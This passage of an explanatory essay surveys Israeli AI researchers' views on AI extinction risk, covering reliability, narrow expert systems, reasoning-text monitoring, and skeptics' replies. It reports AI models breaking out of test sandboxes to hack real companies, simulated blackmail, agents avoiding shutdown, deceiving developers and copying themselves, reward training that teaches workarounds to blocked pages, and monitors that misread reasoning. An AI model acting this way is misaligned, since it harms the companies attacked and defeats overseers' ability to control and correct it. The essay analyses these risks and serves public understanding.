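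Other plans don't allow a second try. An AI trying to take power secretly would have to get every step right if its first serious mistake would alert people. If each step had a 99.5% chance of success, a 1,000-step plan would succeed less than 1% of the time. In this case the limits Shoham describes do protect people, but only while they last. If better checks cut errors by another factor of ten, the same plan would succeed about 61% of the time.

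An unreliable machine may also cause harm when it fails. Shoham told Calcalist that two chatbots had misidentified a stone for him, and that a sculptor can tolerate such a mistake but a surgeon operating on wrong information cannot. Such accidents are a different danger from the one in the extinction argument, but they show that an unreliable system is not necessarily safe, and that a system a customer has good reasons to reject can still be dangerous in other hands.

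### OpenAI's research agents

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which included figures on how its agents performed on real work. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

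Shoham could fairly cite these numbers. More than a year and a half after he complained about unreliable AI, one leading company's own agents still failed at more than half of such tasks. Their success also varied greatly with the kind of work, much as he would expect of systems that lack a compact understanding of what they are doing.

The trend is less favorable to his argument. If each of these tasks had 20 equally difficult steps, a 23% success rate would mean an error rate of about 7.1% per step, and 46% would mean about 3.8%, so the error rate would have nearly halved in seven months. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and the tasks may have changed, because researchers learn what to give their agents and may try harder work as their trust grows. But the figures don't suggest a fixed limit.

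They also show that AI can be useful well below 95%. Let *T* be the time a task takes a person, *p* the chance that the agent completes it and *c* the time needed to check the result. Handing it over then saves on average

*pT* − *c*.

Using AI for a three-hour task saves more than an hour on average if it has a 46% chance of success and checking the result takes 15 minutes. A research laboratory can work this way because an expert checks the results and discards the failures, but a bank can't because its customers see the mistakes. Shoham's rule that 5% nonsense is fatal therefore suits the market he sells to better than it suits the laboratories that build AI. Those laboratories matter most for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

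These figures don't measure danger, because an agent that completes 79% of its tasks could be more or less obedient than one that completes 25%. They support Shoham's description of what machines can do now more than any forecast based on it.

### Shashua's alternative: expert intelligence

In *Entering a New World of "Artificial General Intelligence"* (2018), Shashua described the AI of the day as "narrow intelligence" with far-reaching implications for society. By 2024, narrow intelligence had become his goal.

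He pursues it at doubleAI, formerly AA-I Technologies or AAI, with Shai Shalev-Shwartz, his co-author on the 2020 work on misaligned machines. A July 2026 Calcalist article dates the company's founding to 2024, but Globes' *Amnon Shashua's AA-I unveils new approach to AI* puts it in Jerusalem in August 2023. Calcalist's *Shashua’s stealth AI startup raises hundreds of millions* describes the company as a collective of researchers who at first mainly published papers on superintelligence.

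In December 2024, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues published the company's plan in *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, proposing an AI with the knowledge and precision of a top human expert. They argue that researchers chasing AGI forgot to ask whether AI has to be general to solve the most important problems. They hold that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, since people usually make great discoveries by knowing one field extremely well.

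Their diagnosis resembles Shoham's. They call a reasoner "intuitive" if its error rate per step stays the same throughout a problem. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with the number of steps, so it can't go far beyond what it learned in training. A "logical" reasoner avoids errors because each step follows strictly from earlier ones, but this works only in fields with exact rules, such as chess and formal proof. They want a reasoner that works like a scientist, testing each step on examples before relying on it. It could lower its error rate as far as the job required by running more tests.

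They built this idea on computer scientist Leslie Valiant's theory of learning, in which a learner uses examples to find a rule that is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" means the rule may be wrong in a small share of cases. "Probably" allows for a small risk that the examples were misleading. PAC-reasoning applies both allowances to a chain of steps.

In the simplest version, the system works as follows.

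1. An *actor* proposes several ways to carry out the next step. Each comes with a *validator*, a test that can tell whether the output is correct.
2. A *critic* runs every proposal on random examples of the problem and throws out any that fails even once.
3. The system adds a surviving proposal to the chain and repeats the process, going back to try another branch when it gets stuck.
4. When the actor thinks the chain is complete, a *decomposition oracle* judges whether these steps, done correctly, would really solve the original problem.

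If the search fails, the system should answer "I don't know", as an honest expert would.

### What the theorem guarantees

The authors calculate how many examples the critic needs. Let *k* be the largest number of steps allowed, *n* the number of proposals at each step, *e* the share of wrong final answers that the user will tolerate and *r* the accepted risk of unlucky tests. The critic needs at least

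(2*k*/*e*) × log(*nk*/*r*)

examples, where log is the natural logarithm.

For 20 steps, 100 proposals per step, a tolerance of 5% and a risk of 1%, the formula gives about 9,800 examples. The calculation reserves half of the 5% for mistakes in the overall plan and divides the other half among the 20 steps, so each step may be wrong in at most 0.125% of cases. A proposal worse than that has about five chances in a million of passing 9,800 tests. With 2,000 proposals, the risk that any bad one passes is about 1%.

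For 40 steps, the number of examples rises to about 20,600, so the work slightly more than doubles. The success rate of an intuitive reasoner with a fixed 5% error rate per step would fall from 36% to 13%. The method is attractive because testing can keep a long chain reliable with a reasonable amount of work.

A second version suits computer programs. A programmer often writes the main part of a program first, with calls to smaller parts that don't exist yet. The critic can record the inputs those smaller parts receive and later test them on the same inputs. This version needs half as many examples and no decomposition oracle, but the actor must supply a simple, possibly very slow, version of each missing part to test against.

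The proof has a small gap because it assumes that the actor fixed its proposals before seeing any test results, and it counts only the steps in the final chain. A system that tries thousands of branches has more chances to accept a bad proposal, and an actor that adapts to earlier results needs fresh examples. Counting every branch raises the number inside the logarithm, so it requires relatively little extra testing. Using fresh examples at each step would require more, but neither change invalidates the idea.

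The assumptions are much more restrictive. Somebody has to supply random examples that resemble the problems the system will face, because the guarantee covers only the average case, not rare cases or ones chosen by an opponent. The validators have to be right, and the oracle has to recognize a sound plan. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that validators could come from experiments, problems whose answers are easy to check, or brute-force calculation on small cases. They acknowledge that both validators and oracles depend on the field, which will make the method hard to extend to poorly understood fields.

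The same difficulty limits the theorem as a safety guarantee. A validator checks whether an output meets its specification, and a harmful request can have a clear specification. If nobody can write a test for "leaves people in control", the system can't check for it, and the *Matrix* problem from the 2020 paper returns. Very low error rates also require many examples. If the user in the example would tolerate only one wrong answer in a million, the critic would need almost 490 million. For much the same reason, Mobileye's founders rejected counting miles as a way to prove that cars are safe.

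### Results at doubleAI, and a surprise from Claude

The company's first results came from a field with excellent validators. Graphics processors, the chips that also train AI models, run short programs called kernels, and a computer can check both whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. Schweiger (2026) reports in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code* that in March 2026 doubleAI's system WarpSpeed rewrote the kernels in a library that the chipmaker Nvidia's engineers had refined over a decade. The new versions ran 3.6 times faster on average, and every kernel the company tested improved. doubleAI said in its announcement that leading coding agents from other companies had produced faulty solutions in about 40% of the tasks.

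In May, doubleAI's *WarpSpeed Just Beat Cursor* (2026) compared WarpSpeed with a team of agents from Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. It reported that in one day WarpSpeed produced kernels that beat already optimized ones on 90% of a benchmark's problems, with an average speed-up of 2.24 times. Cursor's agents worked for three weeks, beat the optimized kernels on 63% of the problems and averaged a speed-up of 1.38 times. doubleAI ran these tests itself, but others can repeat tests of this kind.

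In October doubleAI turned to mathematics. Globes reported that it had solved the longest path problem, a 38-year-old question about routes through a network. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский стартап бросил вызов гигантам ИИ-индустрии в решении математических задач* (2026) describes the result only as an advance on the problem, made for about $2,000. A few days later the company launched its first commercial product, a model that writes more efficient code for graphics processors.

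These results show that the approach can work in fields where answers are easy to check, but not that a general model needs it. In 2024, the authors grouped OpenAI's o1 and similar systems with the game-playing programs as machines that lack intelligence, because they search for answers without learning anything new while they work. They wrote that an intuitive reasoner "cannot deviate significantly from prior experience on complex problems".

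In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude settled another of Valiant's ideas, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, and wrote a 70-page article about it. Shashua told Globes that the solution was "dumbfounding" and called the recent run of results an "AlphaGo Zero moment" in mathematics. Claude, a general model, had surprised him with its choice of tools, which differed greatly from prior experience.

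Shashua's theory is consistent with part of this, since mathematics has exact rules and the 2024 paper allowed for precise reasoning in such fields. גלעד (2026), in *אנחנו עומדים בפני בינת־על*, a Hebrew version of the interview, reports that he thinks the lack of absolute verification is holding back a similar revolution in software, physics and chemistry for now. In March he had made a related point, that today's language models collapse where data are scarce and validation is complex. The dispute between the general and expert approaches therefore now concerns fields where no computer can simply confirm the answer. OpenAI's 46% suggests that general models are making progress in at least some of them.

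### Does narrowness remove the risk?

Shashua seems to have made no clear public statement about whether AI could wipe out humanity. The 2024 paper doesn't discuss alignment or control. The headline of the Hebrew interview quotes him as saying that "we are facing superintelligence", but the subject is science. On Mobileye's website he looks forward to AI "expanding to other fields to benefit humanity", which doesn't address the danger. His earlier writing put the dangers of AGI in the distant future, but in 2023 he called alignment a pressing issue. His silence since then doesn't make him a public skeptic, and he shouldn't be counted among those who expect disaster either.

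Building narrow systems, as he plans, does reduce the risk described in the extinction argument in several ways. A system whose knowledge is limited to kernels has no information about its operators, so it can't work out that preventing a shutdown would help it. Its task ends when the tests pass. It also lacks knowledge of how to persuade people or move money, which are among the power-gaining abilities that premise 1 of the argument concerns. If doubleAI built only systems like this, its superintelligence would resemble a chess program, which can beat every human player without threatening anyone.

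Breaking into computers is also narrow, however, and it has an almost perfect validator, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't. A method that works well where success is easy to check could therefore become very good at one of the abilities that safety researchers fear most. In chemistry and biology, experiments serve as slower validators. The method should help less with political strategy, because nobody has a quick test for a plan to win over a government.

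Faster kernels can also speed up the training of other AI systems. The Nvidia library that WarpSpeed rewrote analyzes networks and doesn't train language models, but the same skill applies to the code that does. If such a system doubled the speed of code that took up half of a model's training time, training would take three quarters as long. A system with only this narrow skill could thus help someone else build a general AI, without pursuing any aim of its own.

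Narrow systems can also be combined into a broad one. Shashua said in doubleAI's March announcement that the impact would be transformative "if we can copy and paste expertise into the world". Someone could copy the expertise of a programmer, a chemist and a financial expert, then put an agent in charge of all three systems. Shoham's company sells software for managing several agents at once. Each system might be harmless by itself, but a risk assessment would have to cover the whole combination, including the managing agent's goal.

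The company plans to move beyond kernels. Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* reported in August 2026 that the company wants users to be able to describe what they need software to do, and the system would then write the code and check that it works. Progress was slower than Shashua had expected, but each new field for which the company finds validators makes its system less narrow, because PAC-reasoning is a general method and only the validators are specific to a field.

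Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz had already given the best argument against relying on narrowness. The self-driving cars in their 2020 paper only drove, yet they got rid of their passengers. Limiting the cars to driving reduced the damage but didn't stop them from working against their makers. The safest reading of the expert approach is that it reduces the number of ways a system could become dangerous, provided that its developers choose harmless fields and keep the experts separate, neither of which the theorem requires.

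### What the founders stand to gain

Shoham and Shashua both have money and reputations at stake. Shoham warns that language models are unreliable, and he runs a company that markets its products as reliable. He told Globes that AI21's model, Jamba, made "almost zero errors" for its customers, citing the digital bank One Zero as an example. One Zero was not an independent customer, because Shashua controls the bank and was then AI21's chairman.

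*אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* (אורבך, 2026) reports that AI21 had raised $636 million by July 2026 but had cut its staff from 180 to 70 in May. According to *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* (גלעד, 2026), the company has changed its business focus four times, and Shoham and Goshen have a new product with Nvidia's support. A company in this position has good reason to tell customers that its larger competitors' models can't be trusted. But because investors like to hear about AI's long-term power, it has no obvious reason to play that down, and Shoham does not always do so.

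Shashua left AI21 in July 2026. שחף (2026), in *אמנון שעשוע*, reports him saying that he had in practice left three or four years earlier. Only a few months before his departure, Shoham had described him as actively involved in the company's strategy and technology, though less than the other two founders. On either account, Shoham's views on extinction are his own, not a joint position of the company's founders.

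Shashua's interests now lie mostly in doubleAI, which has raised more than $220 million from investors including Nvidia, at a valuation of $1 billion. He gains if people believe that superintelligence is near, that his method will reach it and that it will do good. He also owned about 38% of Mentee Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots, when Mobileye agreed in January 2026 to buy it for $900 million. His share came to an estimated $341 million in cash and Mobileye stock.

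A founder's financial interest is a reason to check his claims, and how much checking they need depends on the kind of claim. If he says that his model makes almost no errors, the listener has to trust him or see the data, but anyone can check his claim that errors compound by calculating that 0.95 to the 20th power is about 36%. The theorem about PAC-reasoning can be judged by its proof. Shoham's remark that Hinton's conclusion is a stretch falls somewhere in between, since it rests on expert judgment but doesn't depend on secret information.

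Shoham made a mild version of the motive objection. When the Globes reporters asked about Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, he pointed out that it was a business, not a philanthropic venture, and said people should wait to see what it did in practice. The same advice applies to AI21 and doubleAI, and would apply to a company whose founders warned of extinction, but it doesn't settle whether any of these founders are right.

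## 2025–2026: Agents, new warnings and the skeptics' answers

Shoham and Shashua explained their views in long interviews. Goldberg, who had declined to debate AGI in 2023, addressed rogue AI in one line on the social network Bluesky. On October 29, 2025, Goldberg (2025) posted a question about whether he feared a future in which world leaders use AI assistants and a rogue AI exploits this access to control the world. He answered "well maybe", but he worried more about a near future in which influential people "act on random AI advice".

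Goldberg's objection is mild and concerns priorities. He doesn't deny any premise of the extinction argument, and the question was about control of the world, not about everyone dying. The words "near future" suggest that he ranks the dangers this way because people can already follow bad advice from existing assistants. He counts as a public skeptic only in the weakest sense, because he put rogue AI second without calling it impossible or far-fetched. Four days later he asked his followers what they thought of "AI 2027", a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress.

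The two dangers overlap more than Goldberg's ranking suggests. Suppose a minister follows 200 pieces of advice a year without checking them, and 1% are badly wrong. If the errors are random, they could affect any two decisions. A hostile assistant could do far more harm with two bad pieces of advice, because it would target the decisions that mattered most. Both dangers arise from unchecked advice, so people who fear rogue AI have reason to work on Goldberg's problem too. The safeguards differ, though. If the minister's staff check a random tenth of the advice, they will soon learn how often the assistant errs, but they have a 90% chance of missing any one planted piece.

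### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can read those steps to check the AI's advice. Two months before his post about rogue AI, Goldberg published evidence that people misread those steps. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. Mosh Levy of Bar-Ilan University led the study, and Goldberg advised on its design and analysis.

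The researchers first had to find the real influences. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and made the model write the target sentence again. If *M* stands for the sentence the model writes next, an earlier sentence *c* influences the target when

*M*(everything before the target) and *M*(everything before the target except *c*)

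differ in meaning. The models ran without randomness, so only the deletion could cause a difference. Another language model scored how similar the two versions were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. They checked 200 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

Next, 80 people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they read the reasoning up to the target and chose which of four marked earlier sentences would change the target if it were missing. Only one answer was right, so guessing would score 25%. The participants averaged 29%, even though they could see how the changed sentence would begin, and the best scored 48%. Participants did no better if they had a scientific education, were familiar with AI or spent longer on a question. When at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

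In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model starts by working out something else. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint instead.

The example also shows a weakness of the test. The problem states the length of the sprints, so the model can still find it there after the researchers delete the sentence that repeats it. Deletion identifies sentences the model needs, but it can miss a sentence the model uses when the same information appears elsewhere. A reader who chose the sentence about length may have been right about where the model got the number and wrong only about the effect of deleting it.

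The average also combines very different results for the two models. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues call the failure universal, but these figures suggest that some models' reasoning is easier to follow than others'. The researchers didn't test closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT, and harder problems might give different results.

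The finding matters for safety because researchers have proposed reading these texts to catch a model planning something its makers don't want. Levy and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and many others, whose title describes this idea as a "new and fragile opportunity". If people misjudge which sentences matter, a supervisor may worry about a harmless sentence and miss the one that steered the model. A researcher who ranks rogue AI second has thus weakened one reason to think that people could stop it, which is the issue in premise 4 of the extinction argument.

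The method still has some uses. A supervisor who finds a model writing about how to disable a test can stop the model without knowing which earlier sentence led to that. The study casts more doubt on the inference that a model is harmless because its reasoning looks innocent. Software could also run the deletion test without relying on anyone's intuition, though this would take a lot of computing, since a text of 200 sentences contains almost 20,000 pairs to test.

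Models clearly do better when they write out their reasoning steps, even if readers misunderstand how the steps help. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open mathematical problem in one attempt in May 2026, but it describes the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled". Meanwhile, users have to decide which answers to trust, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that they use the reasoning text to do so because models don't guarantee correct answers.

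### The warning from inside Anthropic

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Coxon's public post, which accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible. According to Tom's Hardware, Coxon expects that superhuman systems able to "hack anything" and gain real power will arrive soon.

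Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two who were staying at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employees were, the more they worried.

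These probabilities are personal judgments. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when asked specifically about this happening through loss of control of AI. A disaster from losing control can't be more likely than a disaster from AI of any kind, so the wording of the question apparently changes the answer a great deal. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks's firsthand accounts of their employers deserve more weight than their numbers.

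### Haddad on money, fiction and dependence

Uzi Haddad, who heads the AI program at the Jerusalem College of Technology, replied within days. Kempinski (2026), in *Israeli AI expert shatters scariest doomsday scenarios*, a September 15 interview for the Israeli news service Arutz Sheva, quotes him as saying that "AI won't destroy humanity". He can therefore be called a public skeptic without the caveats that Goldberg needs. Haddad was responding partly to a widely shared post by a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, evidently Coxon, and thought the intensity of the reaction should itself raise questions.

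Haddad sees a struggle over an enormous market behind the safety debate. Companies that sell closed models are losing business to open models, which other companies can run and adapt for themselves. He says one large Israeli company cut its AI costs by about 90% by switching. He thinks regulation may be necessary to protect the public, but it could also strengthen the technology giants by making it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market.

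This objection about motives is plausible for regulation, since large companies can usually bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones. It doesn't explain Coxon's resignation well, because Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. It also doesn't explain why Hubinger would announce that Anthropic lacked a plan while the company was preparing to go public.

Haddad also thinks that decades of science fiction have shaped the public's fear, and that doomsday scenarios make good publicity. Fiction may well explain why the idea spreads so easily, but that doesn't show whether the idea is true. Shalev-Shwartz used the overflowing cauldron from *Fantasia* to introduce a technical problem about rewards, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the film.

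Instead of extinction, Haddad fears people becoming so dependent on machines that they lose the ability to think for themselves. He advises users not to treat AI as "some kind of oracle" whose answers they approve immediately. AI saves a lot of time when the user knows the field well enough to check its answers and catch mistakes.

Haddad's advice is sensible, but it works only while the user can follow the answer. A week after the interview, Alon Korngreen (2026), a professor, wrote in *הצורך במסוגלות* ("The need for competence") that he sometimes doesn't understand what Claude and ChatGPT tell him because they are simply smarter than he is. He said this damaged his picture of himself as an expert. If experts can no longer check the answers, Haddad's advice leaves them to trust the machine or stop using it.

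Dependence may therefore lead to loss of control, because people who can't judge a system's decisions without its help will find it hard to correct the system. Professor Guy Hochman comes close to this point in a 2026 opinion article, *AI may not take over the world*, whose headline continues, "We could simply hand it control one decision at a time". He argues that the most plausible danger is people steadily giving up privacy, freedom and judgment because AI keeps producing better-looking answers. Hochman contrasts this with a conscious machine turning against humanity, but a system doesn't have to seize control that people have already given it. Haddad and Hochman may be right that dependence is the likelier harm, but it could still make extinction more likely.

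### Other Israeli answers that autumn

Some Israeli experts sounded more alarmed than Haddad. In The Jerusalem Post's *Forget robots*, published on September 23, 2026, Shmuel Itzkowitz, who founded the computer science faculty at the College of Management, called AI "a real danger to humanity". He worries most about flawed decisions that look objective. For example, a system that learns from discriminatory records can repeat the discrimination when it assesses people for loans or jobs. He wants enforceable rules and wants companies to put safety first, even if that delays a product.

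That quotation isn't enough to count Itzkowitz among those who expect extinction, but he shouldn't be called a public skeptic either. The headline and a photo caption contrast biased data with a robot apocalypse, but the article doesn't attribute that contrast to him.

In *שוליית הקוסם ומרוץ הבינה המלאכותית* ("The sorcerer's apprentice and the AI race"), Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler (2026) described an unusual warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wrote in his essay "An Alien Mind" that systems smarter than people were approaching in important fields, including the development of the next generations of AI. Her title refers to the tale, also used in *Fantasia*, of an apprentice who starts a magical process he can't stop.

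Vardi, the émigré who signed the 2023 extinction statement, told the Israeli science site Hayadan on October 4 that he fears an investment bubble whose collapse would do serious economic damage (*עתיד הבינה המלאכותית*, 2026). In the long run, though, he expects AI to have a much greater effect than the internet. He had once expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. Now self-driving cars are arriving more slowly than he expected, and doctoral students in mathematical fields ask him what place they will have. This is a good reason to be cautious about anyone's forecasts, including his own low estimate of the risk of extinction.

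Vardi also disagrees with Haddad about fiction. He thinks science-fiction writers often imagined the social effects of intelligent machines better than computer scientists did. He reads Isaac Asimov's robot stories as being about what happens when simple rules are applied to a complicated human world. "Robots are simple, people are a complicated thing", he told the interviewer in Hebrew.

Roey Tzezana, a futures researcher, is more worried. He co-founded the SHIELD.ai Institute, an AI safety organization, and directs its research. On October 12 he spoke to the Silicon Club, a forum of Israeli technology chief executives. Hayadan's *כשהבינה המלאכותית לומדת לעקוף את הכללים* (2026) reports that he began with the "desert kites" of the Middle East, huge stone traps that hunters built thousands of years ago. The walls were low at first and didn't alarm the animals, but they gradually converged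 on an enclosure that was hard to escape. Tzezana compared this to AI, in which each improvement looks limited and useful on its own.

Tzezana's comparison is loose, because hunters built those walls on purpose and nobody is designing AI progress as a trap. But small steps can lead somewhere dangerous even if nobody planned it. Tzezana has a professional interest in the subject, as Shoham has in unreliable models, so his examples matter more than his metaphor. They include chess experiments, simulated blackmail and a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He recommends isolating and supervising agents and running safety tests. Haddad's remarks about money and fiction don't explain such incidents, but he also made a technical argument.

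### Why predicting words doesn't rule out goals

Haddad pointed out that a language model, at its core, predicts the next word, and that its growing abilities come from systems that connect it to other tools. The agency objection is usually based on the first point, but the second undermines it, because a model with tools can act in the world.

An agent works in a loop.

1. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text.
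2. Software selects a piece, and the model continues until it has written a complete message or command.
3. If the text is a command, such as one to open a web page, the software carries it out.
4. The software adds the result to the record, and the model starts again.

Every part of this is prediction in Haddad's sense, and hundreds of rounds of prediction can add up to a completed project. In June 2025, Goldberg responded to the claim that AI agents are "just software around LLMs" (large language models). He called this true by definition but said that it "misses the point", because engineers had not yet worked out good practices for such software. He was discussing engineering rather than danger, but his reply applies here too.

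"Prediction" is also a misleading word for a model trained with rewards, because such training shifts the probabilities from what people usually write towards whatever earns reward. Suppose a model reaches a page it isn't allowed to open. At first it reports the problem 90% of the time and looks for a workaround the other 10%. If workarounds sometimes complete the task and earn a reward, training makes the model look for them more often. If each round multiplies the odds by 1.65, the model will look for a workaround 94% of the time after ten rounds.

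The model still calculates the next word, but it no longer forecasts what a person would write, and it has acquired a tendency that its makers may not want. Developers can use the same process to make the behavior rarer by penalizing it. Either way, people who know only that a system predicts words can infer very little about what it will do when it meets an obstacle.

Eran Hildesheim gives a related reply, about minds, in his Zman Yisrael commentary *ה־AI לא צריך לחשוב כמו אדם כדי להכחיד את האנושות* ("AI doesn't need to think like a human to wipe out humanity", 2026). It came out slightly before the interview with Haddad, on the same afternoon, so it isn't a direct answer to him. Hildesheim describes a scenario that senior people in the industry warn about, in which AI systems deceive their developers, copy themselves and act to prevent their own shutdown. They do this to complete their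 task, without consciousness or any survival instinct.

This is essentially Bostrom's argument about shutdown. It means Haddad can't rule out the danger by showing that a model lacks a human-like mind, though it doesn't prove that real systems will resist being shut down.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

Marks had pointed to models from several developers that broke out of secure test environments and into real companies' computers, although nobody had asked them to. Nolan reports that such incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, and that Hugging Face was one of the targets. The testers had therefore asked the models to hack, but not to hack those computers. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, but on August 28 OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public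 model at the time.

The models' actions caused or could have caused real-world harm, and alarmed many researchers at the companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had called for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

The break-outs are good evidence against the idea that a word predictor can't pursue a goal, because hacking into a company takes a series of steps toward a single end. They also support premise 3 better than the older test in which OpenAI's o1 restarted a broken server. Mounk could say that o1 was completing its task in an unexpected way, but nobody had assigned these models to attack a real company. However, if a model mistook the company's computers for part of the test, its attack was an error, which is weaker evidence that its goals differ from its makers'.

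The incidents don't show that the models have lasting goals or seek power. A simpler explanation is that the task supplied the goal and training had not taught the models to give up at a barrier. A power-seeking system would gather money, access or copies of itself beyond what its task required. A system with a lasting goal would pursue the same aim across unrelated tasks, even after the first task had ended, so testers would have to follow an agent through many such tasks to detect it.

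A goal that lasts only as long as a task can still cause trouble. The reason Bostrom gave for an agent to avoid shutdown applies until the task is finished, and the leading agents can now take on work that would take a person a week.

Fewer incidents would not necessarily mean less harm. According to Nolan, executives at both companies say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions more often but can do more harm when they don't. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises tenfold.

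## How far the public skeptics represent Israel's AI researchers

The few outspoken critics could represent the views of most of Israel's AI researchers or of hardly any. There are rough counts of the researchers, but very little evidence of what those who haven't spoken publicly think of the extinction arguments.

### The size of the field

Shoham told Globes in March 2025 that a count of researchers at Israeli academic institutions who focus on core AI "won't reach 100". He said that Stanford alone has that many, and that Israel needs at least twice its current number. He had a reason to stress the shortage, because he chairs the committee that advises the national AI program, and in the same interview he said its budget should be ten times larger.

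The Samuel Neaman Institute's *A review on Human Resource Shortage in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* gives an even lower count of fewer than 70 active university faculty members who specialize in AI and data science. The figure comes from TELEM, the forum of government bodies that runs the national AI program. Shoham advises that program, so the two counts may not be fully independent. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the number of AI faculty "is stagnating".

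Broader definitions produce larger numbers. The Samuel Neaman Institute's *Zuckerman Fund for AI Revolution* reports 270 researchers in AI, data science and smart robotics at universities and colleges, 28% of them at the Technion. The Israel Data Science and AI Initiative, which coordinates research centers at seven universities, counts more than 400 data science researchers there. That group could include statisticians who study hospital records and have never thought about AGI.

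University researchers are probably a small minority of the people who build AI in Israel. In 2017–2018 the Samuel Neaman Institute estimated that about 9,000 people worked on AI, data science and smart robotics in Israeli companies, roughly 4,100 of them with advanced degrees. The institute now warns against relying on these figures, because the number of companies has grown from about 650 to at least 2,000 and its survey did not separate research teams from development teams. University researchers are therefore the only group with a usable count.

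### Israeli names on the warnings

There seems to be no survey in English of what Israeli AI researchers think about AI extinction risk, though one may exist in Hebrew. The names on public appeals are a poor substitute for one. By October 2024, at least three people at Israeli institutions had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning from May 2023: Dov Dori, an emeritus professor at the Technion; Rinat Rosenberg-Kima, an assistant professor there; and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the Hebrew University.

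Shalev-Shwartz, who wrote in his slides that most AI researchers were not scared, also co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) lists him among the paper's notable authors, along with Hinton and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The paper is better evidence of his opinion than the signature, because a co-author has normally worked through the argument.

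Shalev-Shwartz therefore counts as a skeptic, in a narrow sense, in 2020 and as worried about AGI by 2024. His position changed less than this suggests, because he never thought anyone knew how to control an AGI and only had to conclude that it might arrive sooner than he had expected.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organizers verified signatures by email or personal contact, so the names are probably genuine. The count of three is a minimum, because the list gives employers and not countries, and a researcher in Google's Israeli office would appear only under Google. As with Vardi, the signatures of Dori and Rosenberg-Kima don't show how likely they think extinction is.

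Two other appeals, both from the Future of Life Institute, are less useful for counting Israelis because members of the public could sign them and neither total is broken down by country. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) drew 31,810 signatures. *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It later passed 134,000 signatures.

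The best-known Israeli on both the pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence warning is the historian Yuval Noah Harari. An early list of the pause letter's signatories, copied in SchoolsCompared's *Stop now further development of Chat GPT and other AI* (2023), gives his affiliation as the Hebrew University. In 2025 he warned that superintelligence could destroy the "operating system of human civilization", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. He isn't a machine-learning researcher, so he doesn't affect the count of researchers.

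Some Israelis work full time on extinction risk from AI, mostly outside the departments Shoham had in mind. David Manheim founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Vanessa Kosoy, who has led AI research there, is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, which she hopes will one day let researchers prove that a system is aligned. Roey Tzezana's safety institute is another example. A count limited to core AI faculty would exclude Shoham and could exclude all of these people too.

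### What a handful of opinions can show

Suppose a field has *N* researchers, of whom *s* are known skeptics and *w* are known to be worried. If nobody knows what the others think, the true share of skeptics lies between

*s*/*N* and (*N* − *w*)/*N*.

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 6 are known skeptics and 4 are known to be worried. The share of skeptics could be anywhere from 6%, if the other 90 all take the danger seriously, to 96%, if they all reject it.

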